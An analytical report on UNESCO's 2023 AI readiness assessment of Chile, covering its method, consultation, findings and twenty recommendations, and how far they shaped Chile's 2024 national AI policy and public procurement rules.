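# Chile's UNESCO AI readiness assessment and what followed from it

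## The UNESCO Recommendation and how Chile was assessed

In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO also created the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a questionnaire and procedure for assessing how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. In 2023 Chile became the first country to complete the RAM. UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023), the "readiness report", diagnoses the state of the country's laws, institutions and infrastructure, summarizes consultations with more than 300 people, and makes twenty recommendations.

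UNESCO has since used the same method in dozens of other countries, with Chile as its showcase. In Chile, the assessment contributed to a revision of the government's 2021 National AI Policy. On 2 May 2024, Aisén Etcheverry, the minister of science, presented the updated policy and an AI bill at the presidential palace. UNESCO (2024) described both as "following" its recommendations.

The readiness report gives two accounts of how the update of Chile's AI policy began. In her foreword, Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, applauds the Chilean government for taking the initiative to update its strategy and thanks it for inviting UNESCO to assist. A later chapter credits UNESCO's guidelines with making it possible to start updating the policy's ethical part. Foresight Consulting (2024), the Chilean consultancy that did most of the work, supports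 the foreword's account, saying that the Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (the Ministry of Science) wanted a new policy and that the RAM was "a complementary exercise".

### The Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs. It is based on four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these values concrete enough for policy: proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; and adaptive governance involving many parties.

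Much of this is so general that few governments would object, but some of it is more demanding. The Recommendation says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that as a rule people should not leave life and death decisions to a machine. It also says that people should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them. If the decision affects their rights, they should be able to get the reasons and put their case to a staff member who has the power to correct it.

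The Recommendation then sets out what governments should do to apply the principles in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and labour, and health. UNESCO offers no single definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology. It also acknowledges that the principles can conflict in practice, as transparency can with privacy, and leaves states to weigh them case by case.

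The Recommendation's adoption created no new law for Chile. The operative clause recommends that member states apply the text "on a voluntary basis", through whatever legislative or other steps fit their constitutions. Chile's Congress also had nothing to ratify. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, a working document from before the adoption, explains that the agency invites states to apply the norms in a recommendation and that these norms need no ratification.

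UNESCO's constitution has long required member states to report on how they act on its recommendations. Under Article VIII, each state "shall report periodically" on this, among other things (quoted in United Nations, 1953). The working document has softer wording and invites states to report, generally every four years. UNESCO's practice elsewhere favours the stricter reading. An evaluation of its culture sector (UNESCO, 2024) describes reporting on three culture recommendations as a requirement for all members, although the recommendations themselves are not legally binding. Chile therefore has to report to UNESCO on what it does about AI ethics, but it is not legally required to carry out the Recommendation. The RAM is separate from this duty and is voluntary.

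### How the method works

The RAM originates in paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, where UNESCO acknowledges that states start from different points and promises a method to help "interested Member States" assess where they stand. According to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), UNESCO staff drafted the indicators, and more than 20 outside experts in five sub-groups refined them. UNESCO launched the methodology in Prague on 13 December 2022.

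The questionnaire has five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical and infrastructural. Each is divided into categories of indicators, some qualitative and some quantitative. One opening question is whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. Another is whether the country has a national AI strategy, with ten follow-up questions that include whether the strategy has a budget, whether a diverse team wrote it and whether anyone has assessed its effectiveness. The quantitative items range from data centres per head to the number of "Kaggle grandmasters", the top rank on a website for data-science competitions. UNESCO can fill in many of these figures beforehand from public datasets. If a country is missing from a dataset, the team may use local data that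 are not fully comparable.

UNESCO wants assessors to consider what effect a law has, not just whether it exists. The questions only partly serve that aim. The usual question about effectiveness is whether someone has already evaluated the measure, so a good law and a useless one can get the same answer if nobody has evaluated either.

The RAM gives a country no overall score. UNESCO states that the aim is not to rank countries, though it allows comparison on particular topics so that governments can learn from one another. Rankings still appear in the results because many of the numbers come from other organisations' indexes. Chile's readiness report, for instance, includes the country's 74th place in the International Telecommunication Union's 2020 cybersecurity index, which does not measure readiness for ethical AI.

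UNESCO sets out the procedure in an annex for its field offices, as an example for them to adapt:

1. UNESCO agrees with a country to carry out the assessment and secures high-level political support, so that government agencies will cooperate.
2. It launches a national team, ideally with one of its own regional specialists, a member of the country's UNESCO commission, officials from several ministries, academics, and people from civil society and business.
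3. A local consultant coordinates the team and consolidates its answers.
4. At a launch event the team receives training and agrees on a plan with milestones.
5. The team may meet midway to deal with missing data. Near the end it presents a draft report to a wider group for comment.
6. UNESCO publishes the final report, with a roadmap for the country. The government can ask for a new assessment later to track its progress.

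### Who assessed Chile

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the Chilean assessment through a project that also covered Brazil, Senegal and Morocco, as UNESCO noted when it launched the report. According to Indice Latam's *RAM Methodology*, an article on the Latin American AI Index website, UNESCO contracted Foresight, which finished the work in under a year. Foresight prepared the diagnosis, supported the steering committee and drafted the readiness report. The Ministry of Science coordinated the regional workshops and helped gather information.

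UNESCO's method calls for an "independent" consultant. Two members of Foresight's team, José Antonio Guridi and Julio Pertuzé, had been involved with the 2021 policy they were assessing. *Building resilient technology policy through public participation*, by Guridi, Pertuzé and Cheyre, describes their research as "accompanying and participating in the development of the AI policy" from 2019 to 2022. The paper concludes that wide public participation made the policy resilient enough to survive a change of government. The readiness report gives the policy similar praise, calling its continuity "remarkable" and attributing part of it to participation. When the report considers whether a diverse team wrote the policy, it says the working groups "aimed for inclusive representation", but acknowledges that nobody had stated this explicitly.

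Such an overlap can be useful, because people who were involved in a policy know how it came about. The team also recommended improvements, including a changed action plan, new governance for the policy and early checks on whether it works. But the acknowledgements name both consultants without mentioning their earlier role, which readers need to know to judge the favourable passages.

The RAM offers limited protection here. UNESCO relies on the mixed national team, support from its headquarters, an outside ethics expert where necessary, and the workshop on the draft. It sets no test of independence and does not require consultants to disclose earlier work for the government. UNESCO (2025) has since pointed to open publication and to a "global peer review" at its 2025 forum on AI ethics, but that review came too late for the Chilean report.

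The ministerial steering committee met for the first time on 4 August 2023, after the regional workshops had ended. It was narrower than the national team UNESCO recommends. Foresight describes its members as policymakers from different ministries, so academics, companies and civil society contributed mainly through the consultation.

In July 2024 Foresight published seven lessons from the exercise, including one about these officials. They had little time and gave thin answers when approached individually, but became eager to describe their contributions when brought together and asked about their work with AI "without framing it as an evaluation". In the lesson's heading, Foresight writes that policymakers like to share how they use AI "even if they are not!" Group discussion may also lead people to exaggerate in front of colleagues, which is a weakness because part of the diagnosis depends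 on what ministries told the consultants about themselves. Officials did report large gaps in knowledge, and Foresight found that ministries used to combining databases for welfare programmes were well ahead of others that had barely begun.

Governments also resist assessments in which they expect to do badly. Foresight therefore tied the RAM to something the government already wanted, the new policy. That got the consultants cooperation and good information. It also gave the ministry leading the policy a strong interest in the result.

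### The consultation of June and July 2023

In Foresight's experience, people who meet to discuss AI in general end up repeating commonplaces. The Ministry of Science, with UNESCO, therefore chose six themes and held discussions on each in a different region.

| Theme: the future of AI and... | Region | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Antofagasta (north) | 33 | 21 |
| Democracy | Valparaíso (centre) | 37 | – |
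| Government | Santiago | 38 | – |
| Health, education and security | Bío Bío (centre-south) | 32 | – |
| Regulation | Araucanía (south) | 28 | 7 |
| The environment | Magallanes (far south) | 35 | 5 |

The six meetings drew 203 people in person, and more than 100 experts joined parallel online sessions. Participants used "backcasting", in which they imagined good and bad scenarios for Chile in 2050, then reasoned backwards to the steps the country would have to take now to reach the good ones and avoid the bad. The consultants analysed the material by hand and with language-processing software.

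In Antofagasta, a mining region, people talked about machines taking over the most dangerous jobs and miners moving to safer ones. They also feared that AI would replace workers faster than they could find new roles. In Magallanes, people hoped for systems that would warn of forest fires or breaches of environmental rules before the damage occurred. They worried about the energy large models consume, electronic waste and the rare elements in the hardware.

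Foresight takes such contrasts as evidence that Chileans in different regions imagine AI differently, but the consultation's design only weakly supports that conclusion because the organisers assigned each region a single theme. People in Magallanes, for example, would be expected to talk about the environment because that was their theme. The discussion of mining in Antofagasta is better evidence, because the theme there was work in general and the participants raised mining themselves. To separate the effect of region from that of theme, the organisers would have had to ask at least two regions the same question.

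The sessions were also limited by how many people took part and how they were selected. Foresight warns that people who attend such exercises typically select themselves and may not represent society. Accounts of who attended the Chilean sessions also differ. UNESCO's readiness report lists academia, industry, the public sector and civil society, while its launch notice adds members of the general public. Guridi, a co-founder of Foresight, told Indice Latam that the team had found "an overall optimistic view of AI" in Chile, but the views of some 300 people interested enough in AI to give up their time cannot establish that. The sessions are more useful as a source of concerns and ideas than as a measure of opinion.

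The sessions also had gaps as a source of ideas. The Bío Bío group identified no opportunities for security, one of its three subjects. In the same session, participants proposed controlled spaces for safe experimentation. The drafters likened these to regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which firms test products under relaxed rules, but noted that no participant had used the term.

Foresight's best example of the consultation changing the report is culture. Participants raised the effect of generative AI on the creative industries, which none of the six themes covered, and a working group on the subject became one of the twenty recommendations. Culture was already a category in UNESCO's questionnaire, though, so the diagnosis could have led to the same recommendation without the consultation. On other points, participants mostly reinforced what officials were already telling the consultants,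 above all that regulation moves more slowly than the technology, which is the last of Foresight's lessons.

### First to finish

The foreword to UNESCO's readiness report calls Chile the "very first country to complete" the RAM, and two pages later the report calls it "one of the first countries in the world to implement" it. These statements are compatible because several countries began at about the same time and Chile finished first. When Indice Latam's article appeared, after May 2024, the reports on Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were still to come. UNESCO's press release of May 2024 describes Chile as the first to "implement and finalize" the method, but the readiness report supports only the claim that Chile was the first to finalize it.

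The exact launch date is uncertain because UNESCO's launch notice is undated and the readiness report gives only the year 2023. The report must have come out after the August committee meeting, which it mentions, and before the palace event of 2 May 2024.

In the launch notice, UNESCO said it was working with more than fifty countries, and by November 2025 it was implementing the RAM in over 70. These figures count countries where work is under way, and UNESCO gives no total for those that have finished. By late 2025 it was citing results from Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya. India released its report at a summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026), and Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* covers El Salvador's. With Chile, that makes at least seven countries with results, and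 the real number is probably much higher. Countries are still joining, and AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan started in May 2026.

UNESCO told Indice Latam that it would adjust the RAM together with the countries that had completed it, and Foresight says that the Chilean exercise identified improvements to the method for use in the Southern Hemisphere. In November 2025 UNESCO said this work was in progress under a third McGovern-funded project, which also includes a synthesis of the completed assessments.

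## What the assessment found and recommended

The readiness report describes Chile as it stood in mid-2023. The country did well on internet access and online public services, and badly on data protection, research spending and the evaluation of its own programmes. Some of the figures were several years old when UNESCO published them, and a few are wrong or contradict each other.

### Law

Chile's data protection act dated from 1999. By UNESCO's count, legislators had since proposed sixty amendments to it and approved four. The act let people ask an organisation to erase their data and claim compensation for harm. But it did not require organisations to keep the data they collected to a minimum, its penalties were too low, and no single authority enforced it. The Council for Transparency, which handles freedom of information, oversaw public agencies, and other bodies covered the rest. A bill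 to modernise the act and create a data protection agency was in its last stages in Congress.

UNESCO lists eight faults in the act, one of them questionable. It says the act defines personal data too broadly, as any information about an identified or identifiable person, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation uses almost the same words.

No rule required companies or public agencies to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system. Anyone could ask a state body under the freedom of information law, but that law does not cover private firms and helps only people who already suspect that AI is involved. Chile also had no law on oversight, compensation or appeal when an AI system causes harm, though members of Congress had introduced a bill in April 2023 that proposed some remedies. The Recommendation asks for rules on both disclosure and harm, so these were among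 the clearest gaps between it and Chilean law.

Congress had passed no law on how the state buys AI either. In December 2022 ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, had issued standard tender terms for data science and AI projects. UNESCO calls them a binding norm in one chapter and a guideline in another, so it is unclear how far agencies had to follow them. Agencies needed no special approval to buy an AI system.

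### Institutions

Experts told UNESCO about nine obstacles to making AI policy in Chile. Ministries found it hard to coordinate and agree on priorities, funding was short, and many officials knew little about the technology or how to govern it. Presidents serve four-year terms, which makes it hard to carry out policies that have to outlast a government. This remained a problem even though the 2021 AI policy had survived one change of government.

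The policy's Action Plan contained 185 initiatives, with a budget of 26 billion pesos (about US$32 million) over ten years, an average of some US$173,000 per initiative. Funding was still a weak point in 2026, according to the Latin American AI Index, a yearly ranking by Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the UN's economic commission for the region. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) reports the index's finding that only Brazil and Colombia had a budget to carry out their national AI strategies.

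Chile also knew little about whether its programmes worked. Nobody had evaluated the 2021 policy on gender equality in science, the plan to close the digital divide or the new tender terms. Some of these were too recent for a fair test, and the government had evaluated older measures, such as the freedom of information law and its digital health services.

One school programme, which gave pupils free laptops, had been properly evaluated. In February 2022 the government's budget office found no evidence that the laptops improved pupils' marks, attendance or motivation, or that pupils used technology more for studying. The programme was still due to hand out 143,000 computers in 2023. UNESCO reports both facts without connecting them, but they suggest that evaluation does little good if ministries don't have to respond to it.

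### Skills and research

Chile spent 0.34% of its GDP on research and development in 2020, one of the lowest shares in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. UNESCO found no estimate of government spending on AI research. State agencies had put 11.64 billion pesos into AI projects since 1991, about US$14 million at the exchange rate used for the Action Plan.

Only six AI patents had been filed first with Chile's patent office. That figure leaves out inventions that Chileans patented first in another country, but it is still very low. Teaching had grown faster. Universities and technical institutes offered 39 diplomas and ten master's degrees in AI, machine learning or data science, though only one doctorate.

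Far fewer women than men worked in AI. In 2022 AI specialists made up 0.43% of women and 0.93% of men in the OECD's data. Boys and girls scored almost the same in science in the OECD's PISA tests (445 and 442 points), so test results do not explain the difference. Yet 38.1% of boys and 22.7% of girls in the group UNESCO cites hoped to work in science or technology at age 30. In research, *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) found that women were 18% of Chile's AI authors, against 24% across the region.

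UNESCO was more positive about private investment, writing in its launch notice that AI investment in Chile was "skyrocketing". It cited a rise in venture capital for AI start-ups from US$4 million in 2018 to US$91 million in 2020, but a single large deal can move a total that small, and the series stops three years before the report. *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) gives less favourable figures for the region: Latin America and the Caribbean produce 6.6% of the world's GDP but receive 1.12% of its AI investment.

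### Infrastructure

Mobile networks of 3G or better reached 98% of Chileans, but in 2022 only 10.1% of rural homes had a fast fixed connection, compared with 69.5% of urban homes. Counting mobile connections as well, UNESCO puts access at nearly 100% in cities and 78% in the countryside, so about a fifth of rural households remained offline despite the near-complete mobile coverage.

Chile had 15 data centres, 11 of them in Santiago. That was 0.8 per million people, compared with 5.5 in Luxembourg, the world leader. The number of data centres is a poor measure of computing power, because one can hold many times the equipment of another.

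Three of the 2023 figures have close counterparts in the 2025 index.

| Measure | UNESCO | Soto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development, share of GDP | 0.34% (2020) | 0.36% |
| People using the internet | 88.3% (2020) | 94.5% (2023) |
| Fixed broadband download speed | 229.5 Mbps (June 2023) | 279.5 Mbps |

Connections improved, but research spending barely changed. Brazil, the region's biggest spender on research, devotes 1.19% of GDP to it, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026).

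The 2025 index also measures graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, and Chile is below the regional average. TeleSemana reports that Brazil has 92% of the region's computing capacity. UNESCO's 2023 remark that Chile lagged in computing power is therefore still true, and the newer figures are better evidence for it than the number of data centres was.

Chile has nonetheless come first in every edition of the index. It scored 71.4 points in October 2026, ahead of Brazil and Uruguay. In *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, however, Corvalán (2026) notes large gaps in infrastructure, research and adoption when the comparison includes countries in Europe and Asia. These scores cannot measure progress since 2023. Soto and colleagues warn that even the 2024 and 2025 results are not directly comparable, because the indicators changed.

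The index is also not a fully independent check on the readiness report. Sebastián Adasme, whom UNESCO credits as a member of Foresight's team, is one of the index's coordinators, and the index acknowledges support from Guridi and Foresight. These ties matter little for broadband speeds but more for scores that require judgement, such as those for governance.

### Errors and uncertain figures

For 2012 to 2023, UNESCO reports 4,103 Chilean papers on AI as counted by CENIA and 13,627 as counted by the OECD. Both took their data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, but they differed in which papers they labelled as AI and which types of publication they included. Only CENIA's total includes papers from 2023. Without those 87 papers, the OECD's count is 3.4 times CENIA's.

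The two sources agree much better on the trend. Between 2012 and 2021, annual output grew 2.7 times by CENIA's count and 2.5 times by the OECD's, and both recorded a fall in 2022. Either series can therefore show that Chilean AI research expanded. Comparing Chile with another country, however, requires figures from the same source for both, because differences in labelling could outweigh any real difference between the countries. A third source, the Emerging Technology Observatory, counted 5,972 papers, more than CENIA did, but fewer citations (92,730 against CENIA's 111,838).

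UNESCO also misstates the size of the communications and information sector. It gives the sector's output in 2022 as 6.8 billion pesos, or 340,770 pesos per person. Chile has nearly 20 million inhabitants, so the figure per person implies about 6.8 trillion pesos, a thousand times as much. This is probably a translation error, because the Spanish *billón* means a trillion.

Other slips concern rankings. UNESCO places Chile 72nd of 102 countries for data science on the training website Coursera, but the accompanying table gives 72nd as Chile's overall rank and lists data science separately. The report ranks Chile seventh in the Americas for cybersecurity, while the launch notice ranks it "only fifth" in the region. Both can be right if the notice leaves out the United States and Canada, which ranked above Chile.

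The consultants found that no figures existed for the share of job advertisements that list AI skills, the number of working data scientists, or the number of graduates in data science and robotics. These gaps led directly to a recommendation to collect better statistics.

### The twenty recommendations

UNESCO sorted its advice into three groups and gave each item a deadline and a priority.

| Group | Recommendation | Deadline | Priority |
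|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 1. Speed up the data protection and cybersecurity bills | 2023–24 | High |
| | 2. Create a body to oversee AI and begin discussing an AI law | 2023–24 | High |
| | 3. Explore regulatory sandboxes in critical areas | 2024 | High |
| | 4. Put ethical principles into public purchasing | 2024 | Medium |
| | 5. Use soft rules and guidelines | First half of 2024 | Medium |
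| Institutions | 6. Collect better data on the use of AI | 2024–25 | High |
| | 7. Develop AI strategies for local governments | 2024–26 | High |
| | 8. Update the National AI Policy | 2023–24 | High |
| | 9. Revise its Action Plan | 2023 to first half of 2024 | Medium |
| | 10. Update the policy's governance | 2023–24 | Medium |
| | 11. Check early whether the policy works | 2024–25 | Low |
| Capacity | 12. Develop AI skills | 2024–26 | High |
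| | 13. Attract AI infrastructure and discuss its environmental impact | 2024–25 | High |
| | 14. Assess the effect on jobs and plan retraining | 2024–25 | High |
| | 15. Promote diversity and gender equality in science and technology | Second half of 2024 | Medium |
| | 16. Train local officials and develop certificates for government AI | 2025–26 | Medium |
| | 17. Set up a working group on AI and culture | 2024–25 | Medium |
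| | 18. Study public trust in AI | 2024 | Low |
| | 19. Encourage AI patents | 2024 | Low |
| | 20. Take a fuller part in international standards | 2024 | Low |

UNESCO writes that it gave ten recommendations high priority, but its final table marks only nine that way. Public purchasing is on the earlier list of ten, but the table rates it medium priority. UNESCO does not explain the change, although it describes purchasing rules as a highly efficient way to apply the Recommendation.

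The low rating for early evaluation is harder to defend, because UNESCO repeatedly found that nobody knew whether Chilean programmes worked, and measures of progress are easiest to set up while a policy is new. International standards also receive a low rating, even though the advice on purchasing calls full membership of the relevant committees essential.

Several recommendations covered work that was already under way or planned. Congress was well advanced with both bills in the first recommendation, and the government planned to publish its updated AI policy by the end of 2023. The Ministry of Economy had chosen sectors for AI sandboxes in 2021, and the Ministry of Labour had a commission on the future of work. UNESCO could add urgency or detail to these efforts, but their later success is weak evidence that the assessment caused it.

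Other ideas were newer. UNESCO wanted municipalities to assess how prepared they were and then write their own AI strategies, as Barcelona and Helsinki had. It also proposed open datasets for training models in Chilean Spanish and indigenous languages, and a public website to track the Action Plan. If these appeared later, the report would more likely deserve some of the credit.

The Ministry of Science is solely or jointly responsible for sixteen of the twenty recommendations. The Ministry of Finance appears in only one, on early evaluation, and none has a cost estimate, despite the experts' complaint about money. Some findings have no corresponding recommendation, including UNESCO's observation that Chile had no law on disinformation.

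### Strict rules and room to experiment

In her foreword to the readiness report, Ramos argues that light-touch regulation is not enough. UNESCO takes the same view in its second recommendation, suggesting that an AI law should require systems to explain their decisions, make someone legally responsible for harm and ban unacceptable uses. Developers might also have to assess ethical and legal effects before introducing AI in fields such as health care and justice, and an independent body would audit compliance.

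The proposed ban is weaker than the Recommendation. UNESCO's only example of an unacceptable use is mass surveillance "without proper consent", whereas the Recommendation rejects AI for mass surveillance with no exception for consent. It is hard to see how a whole population could give such consent. The proposal does not mention social scoring, which the Recommendation also rejects.

The third recommendation addresses a different concern, that rules arrive late and overregulation makes innovation more expensive. UNESCO therefore recommends sandboxes in logistics, health, environmental care and the creative industries. Soto and colleagues go further in the opening essay of the 2025 index, writing that the region often puts regulatory debates first and may hinder useful technology as a result. They do not estimate how large this effect is, and CENIA, which Soto directs, exists partly to promote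 AI.

Strict rules and sandboxes can work together. A regulator can require safeguards for systems in general use, let a firm test a new system on a small scale under supervision, and use the results to improve the rules. But health is a field for both prior impact assessments and sandboxes, and UNESCO does not specify whether a hospital would need an assessment before a trial began or which protections a sandbox could never waive.

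Chile also had no obvious agency to supervise a sandbox. Brazil's national data protection authority runs that country's sandbox, one of UNESCO's three examples, and the regulator that enforces privacy law runs Colombia's. Chile had no such authority in 2023. UNESCO assigned the task to the Ministry of Science, which leads the policy for developing AI and so would have had to both encourage the experiments and police them.

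The oversight plans have a similar problem. Under the second recommendation, one specialised body would carry out AI policy, monitor the use of AI and propose better rules, so it would be judging some of its own work. Under the tenth, the preferred option is to strengthen the committee of ministries under the Ministry of Science and to consider a permanent advisory body with members from outside government. UNESCO does not explain how these bodies would relate to the independent auditor.

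UNESCO suggests presidential guidelines on the ethical use of AI in government, with a deadline of mid-2024, because legislation takes a long time. That deadline makes sense for a stopgap, and non-binding guidelines are easier to reconcile with a future law. However, private companies can ignore such guidelines, which also give people no new right to compensation.

UNESCO sees Chile's clean electricity as a chance to attract investment and reduce the AI industry's carbon footprint, and it recommends simpler regulations and permits for data centres. The carbon argument holds only if Chilean data centres replace ones that run on dirtier electricity elsewhere, and clean electricity does not reduce the water they use, which UNESCO also raises as a concern. The same recommendation calls for a working group to investigate AI's environmental impact in Chile. Both tasks have a deadline of 2024–25,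 so the government could make permits easier to get before the working group had reported on which conditions they should contain.

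## The 2024 national AI policy and rules for the public sector

Chile already had an AI policy when UNESCO's consultants began work. The government had approved it by decree in September 2021, after a much broader consultation than the one in 2023. That earlier consultation included 69 regional discussion groups and another 70 that people convened themselves, according to the state gazette (Diario Oficial, 2021). The policy was to run for ten years and covered three areas: enabling factors (talent, infrastructure and data), development and adoption, and ethics, law and socioeconomic effects. At its launch, the Ministry of Science presented 70 priority actions along with the Action Plan's 185 initiatives, according to the weekly Semanario Local. The budget was the US$32 million that UNESCO later cited.

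Aisén Etcheverry became science minister in March 2023. A month later she reconvened the experts who had advised on the 2021 policy, along with some new ones, as Mediabanco reported at the time. She wanted to plan a public policy for the consequences of tools such as ChatGPT. The meeting took place about two months before the first RAM workshop, which supports Foresight's account that the ministry wanted a new policy anyway, but does not prove that she had already decided on a formal update.

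Etcheverry presented the updated policy on 2 May 2024, with UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, attending. The decree in Diario Oficial's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025) is dated 11 April 2024, but the gazette did not publish it until 28 January 2025. The policy still runs to 2031.

### What changed in the text

The ministry (MinCiencia) kept the three axes and put most of the new material into the last one, which it renamed "governance and ethics". MinCiencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) lists 34 objectives and marks 15 of them as new. Fourteen of the new objectives belong to governance and ethics and one to talent, while development and adoption gained none. One of the 14, training officials to use AI ethically, largely repeats the new talent objective. The update also dropped one subject, consumer relations,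 which had its own chapter in MinCiencia's *Plan de Acción* for the 2021 policy.

The policy kept some old targets that Chile was far from meeting. It still aims for AI research and development at or above the OECD average. A footnote gives the 2020 figures for research spending as 2.74 for the OECD and 0.33 for Chile.

The update has five new themes, and the readiness report is a plausible source for most of them.

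| New theme | Closest match in the readiness report | Other influence named in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| International ties | Low-priority advice on technical standards | A regional summit in Santiago in October 2023 |
| Environment and climate | A working group on AI's environmental impact | Chile's climate change law |
| Inclusion and non-discrimination | Advice on diversity and gender equality | None |
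| Children and adolescents | No recommendation | Separate UNESCO and UNICEF advice on children |
| Culture and heritage | A working group on AI and culture | The spread of generative AI |

The policy matches UNESCO's recommendations least closely on children. The match on culture is also imperfect, because UNESCO was concerned about the creative industries, while the only action under the policy's culture heading concerns open databases and research projects to preserve heritage. The policy also has a new objective on disinformation, on which UNESCO made no recommendation.

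### What the assessment contributed

MinCiencia mentions the RAM several times in the policy. It writes that "more than 300 people deliberated on the future of AI" under the method, and it dates the readiness report to October 2023. It also uses UNESCO's figures on mobile coverage, download speeds and data centres. In the chapter on the axes, it says it considered the RAM along with world trends, international debates and a new round of participation. It never links any objective to a specific UNESCO recommendation.

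The policy's introduction gives its main diagnosis in nine points on Chile's strengths and weaknesses. All nine come from the 2023 edition of CENIA's Latin American AI index, not from UNESCO's assessment. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, sat on the expert committee for the policy's update. The seven ethical guidelines under the first principle, from human control to accountability, correspond one by one to the requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. They owe little to UNESCO's list of ten principles. The policy uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

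The RAM's clearest contribution was its consultation sessions, which MinCiencia counts as part of its own process for updating the policy. Without them, the ministry would have had to organise others or make do with less consultation. It then held an online consultation on governance and ethics from January to March 2024, in which 640 people took part. The expert committee, a Senate working group and the October summit gave further advice. Because there were so many contributors, finding the same idea in the readiness report and the policy does not show who it came from, especially as both documents drew on the same participants.

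The ministry's later account goes further. *Traspaso de Gobierno*, the report MinCiencia prepared for its successors in 2026, states that the RAM gave Chile its first structured diagnosis and that the results directly guided the new Action Plan. It adds that in 2022 the ministry had no baseline for comparing how well state institutions could manage data, handle risk or use AI. The RAM can only have filled part of that gap, because its questionnaire describes the country and does not compare agencies. The ministry also had good reason to present its policy as evidence-based, as UNESCO did to present its method as influential.

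UNESCO's narrower claim is that its guidelines made it possible to start on the ethical part of the policy. This fits the text better, since nearly all the new objectives are in that part. But generative AI would have pushed the ministry in the same direction. The handover report lists sexualised images of children, fabricated videos and impersonation among the problems that emerged after 2022, and these explain the new objectives on children and disinformation at least as well as the RAM does.

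### Did the policy take up every recommendation?

UNESCO's statement that the policy followed its recommendations is broadly fair, but the policy did not take up all twenty. It covers data protection, ethical requirements for public purchasing, guidelines for officials, AI skills, retraining, women in technology, renewable energy and international standards. Several of these were already in the 2021 version.

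Other recommendations are missing:

- **Local AI strategies.** UNESCO gave these high priority. The policy promises to consider the needs of each territory but sets no objective for municipalities.
- **A permanent advisory body.** The policy has no chapter on its own governance and creates no such body. The ministry put an advisory council into the AI bill instead, which left it dependent on Congress.
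- **Early evaluation.** The policy provides for indicators of research, economic productivity and women's participation, but not for a test of whether the policy itself works.
- **Regulatory sandboxes.** The term appears in the glossary, but none of the policy's actions involves one.

The policy partly matches the assessment's recommendation for better statistics. MinCiencia admits that Chile has little reliable data on the use of AI and promises indicators, but that objective dates from 2021.

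Some of the missing items may have gone into the new Action Plan, a separate document. MinCiencia writes in the policy that it will draw up the plan "in the future", yet it presented one at the launch. Marca Chile (2024), the country's promotion agency, reported 177 measures, 100 of them with a 2026 deadline. Fourteen ministries were involved, according to *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a slide presentation on the AI bill. The culture ministry, for example, was to assess how AI affects culture, the creative industries and heritage, which is closer to UNESCO's concern than the text of the policy.

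Two things UNESCO had asked for later appeared in some form. The ministry set up a website to report progress on the Action Plan, as the readiness report had proposed. This is perhaps the most likely direct effect of the RAM, because the proposal was specific and new. The ministry also ran a programme for municipalities in 2024 and 2025 with the government's innovation laboratory and the undersecretariat for regional development. The programme taught basic skills and raised awareness of risks, which is less than the local strategies UNESCO had in mind.

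### Guidance for officials and buyers

When UNESCO assessed Chile, officials had no common rules for using AI. MinCiencia then issued Circular 711, with criteria on transparency, explainability, personal data and non-discrimination. The ministry's handover report dates it to 2024, but the policy already mentions a ministerial circular on AI in the state, so guidance of this kind existed when the policy was launched, within UNESCO's mid-2024 deadline. Gobierno Digital's *Plan de Acción de la Estrategia de Datos del Estado* also marks a circular on ethical AI as done, but lists the Ministry of Finance as responsible and gives a deadline of late 2024, so this may be a second document.

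ChileCompra, the purchasing agency, has gone further than a circular in detail, though not in force. Its standard tender terms of December 2022 came from Ethical Algorithms, a project that Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez runs with money from the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory and Chile's research agency. On 12 March 2026 ChileCompra replaced its earlier guidance on buying AI with Directive 44. According to OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026), the directive covers every method of purchase and advises agencies to:

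1. form a team from several disciplines and plan the project before tendering;
2. assess the ethical, legal and technical issues in advance;
3. write algorithmic audits, data protection impact assessments and security measures into the contract;
4. make sure that people can understand decisions in which AI played a part.

This is close to what UNESCO wanted from public purchasing. But the directive is not binding, so an agency can buy a system without following any of it. The OECD could describe only expected benefits because it was writing a few months after publication.

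The RAM probably had little influence on the directive. Ethical Algorithms predates the assessment, and ChileCompra revised its guidance because Congress had reformed the purchasing law. María Paz Hermosilla, who directs the university laboratory behind Ethical Algorithms, was on the expert committee for the 2024 policy, so the policy's line on ethical requirements in public purchasing could have come from her as easily as from UNESCO.

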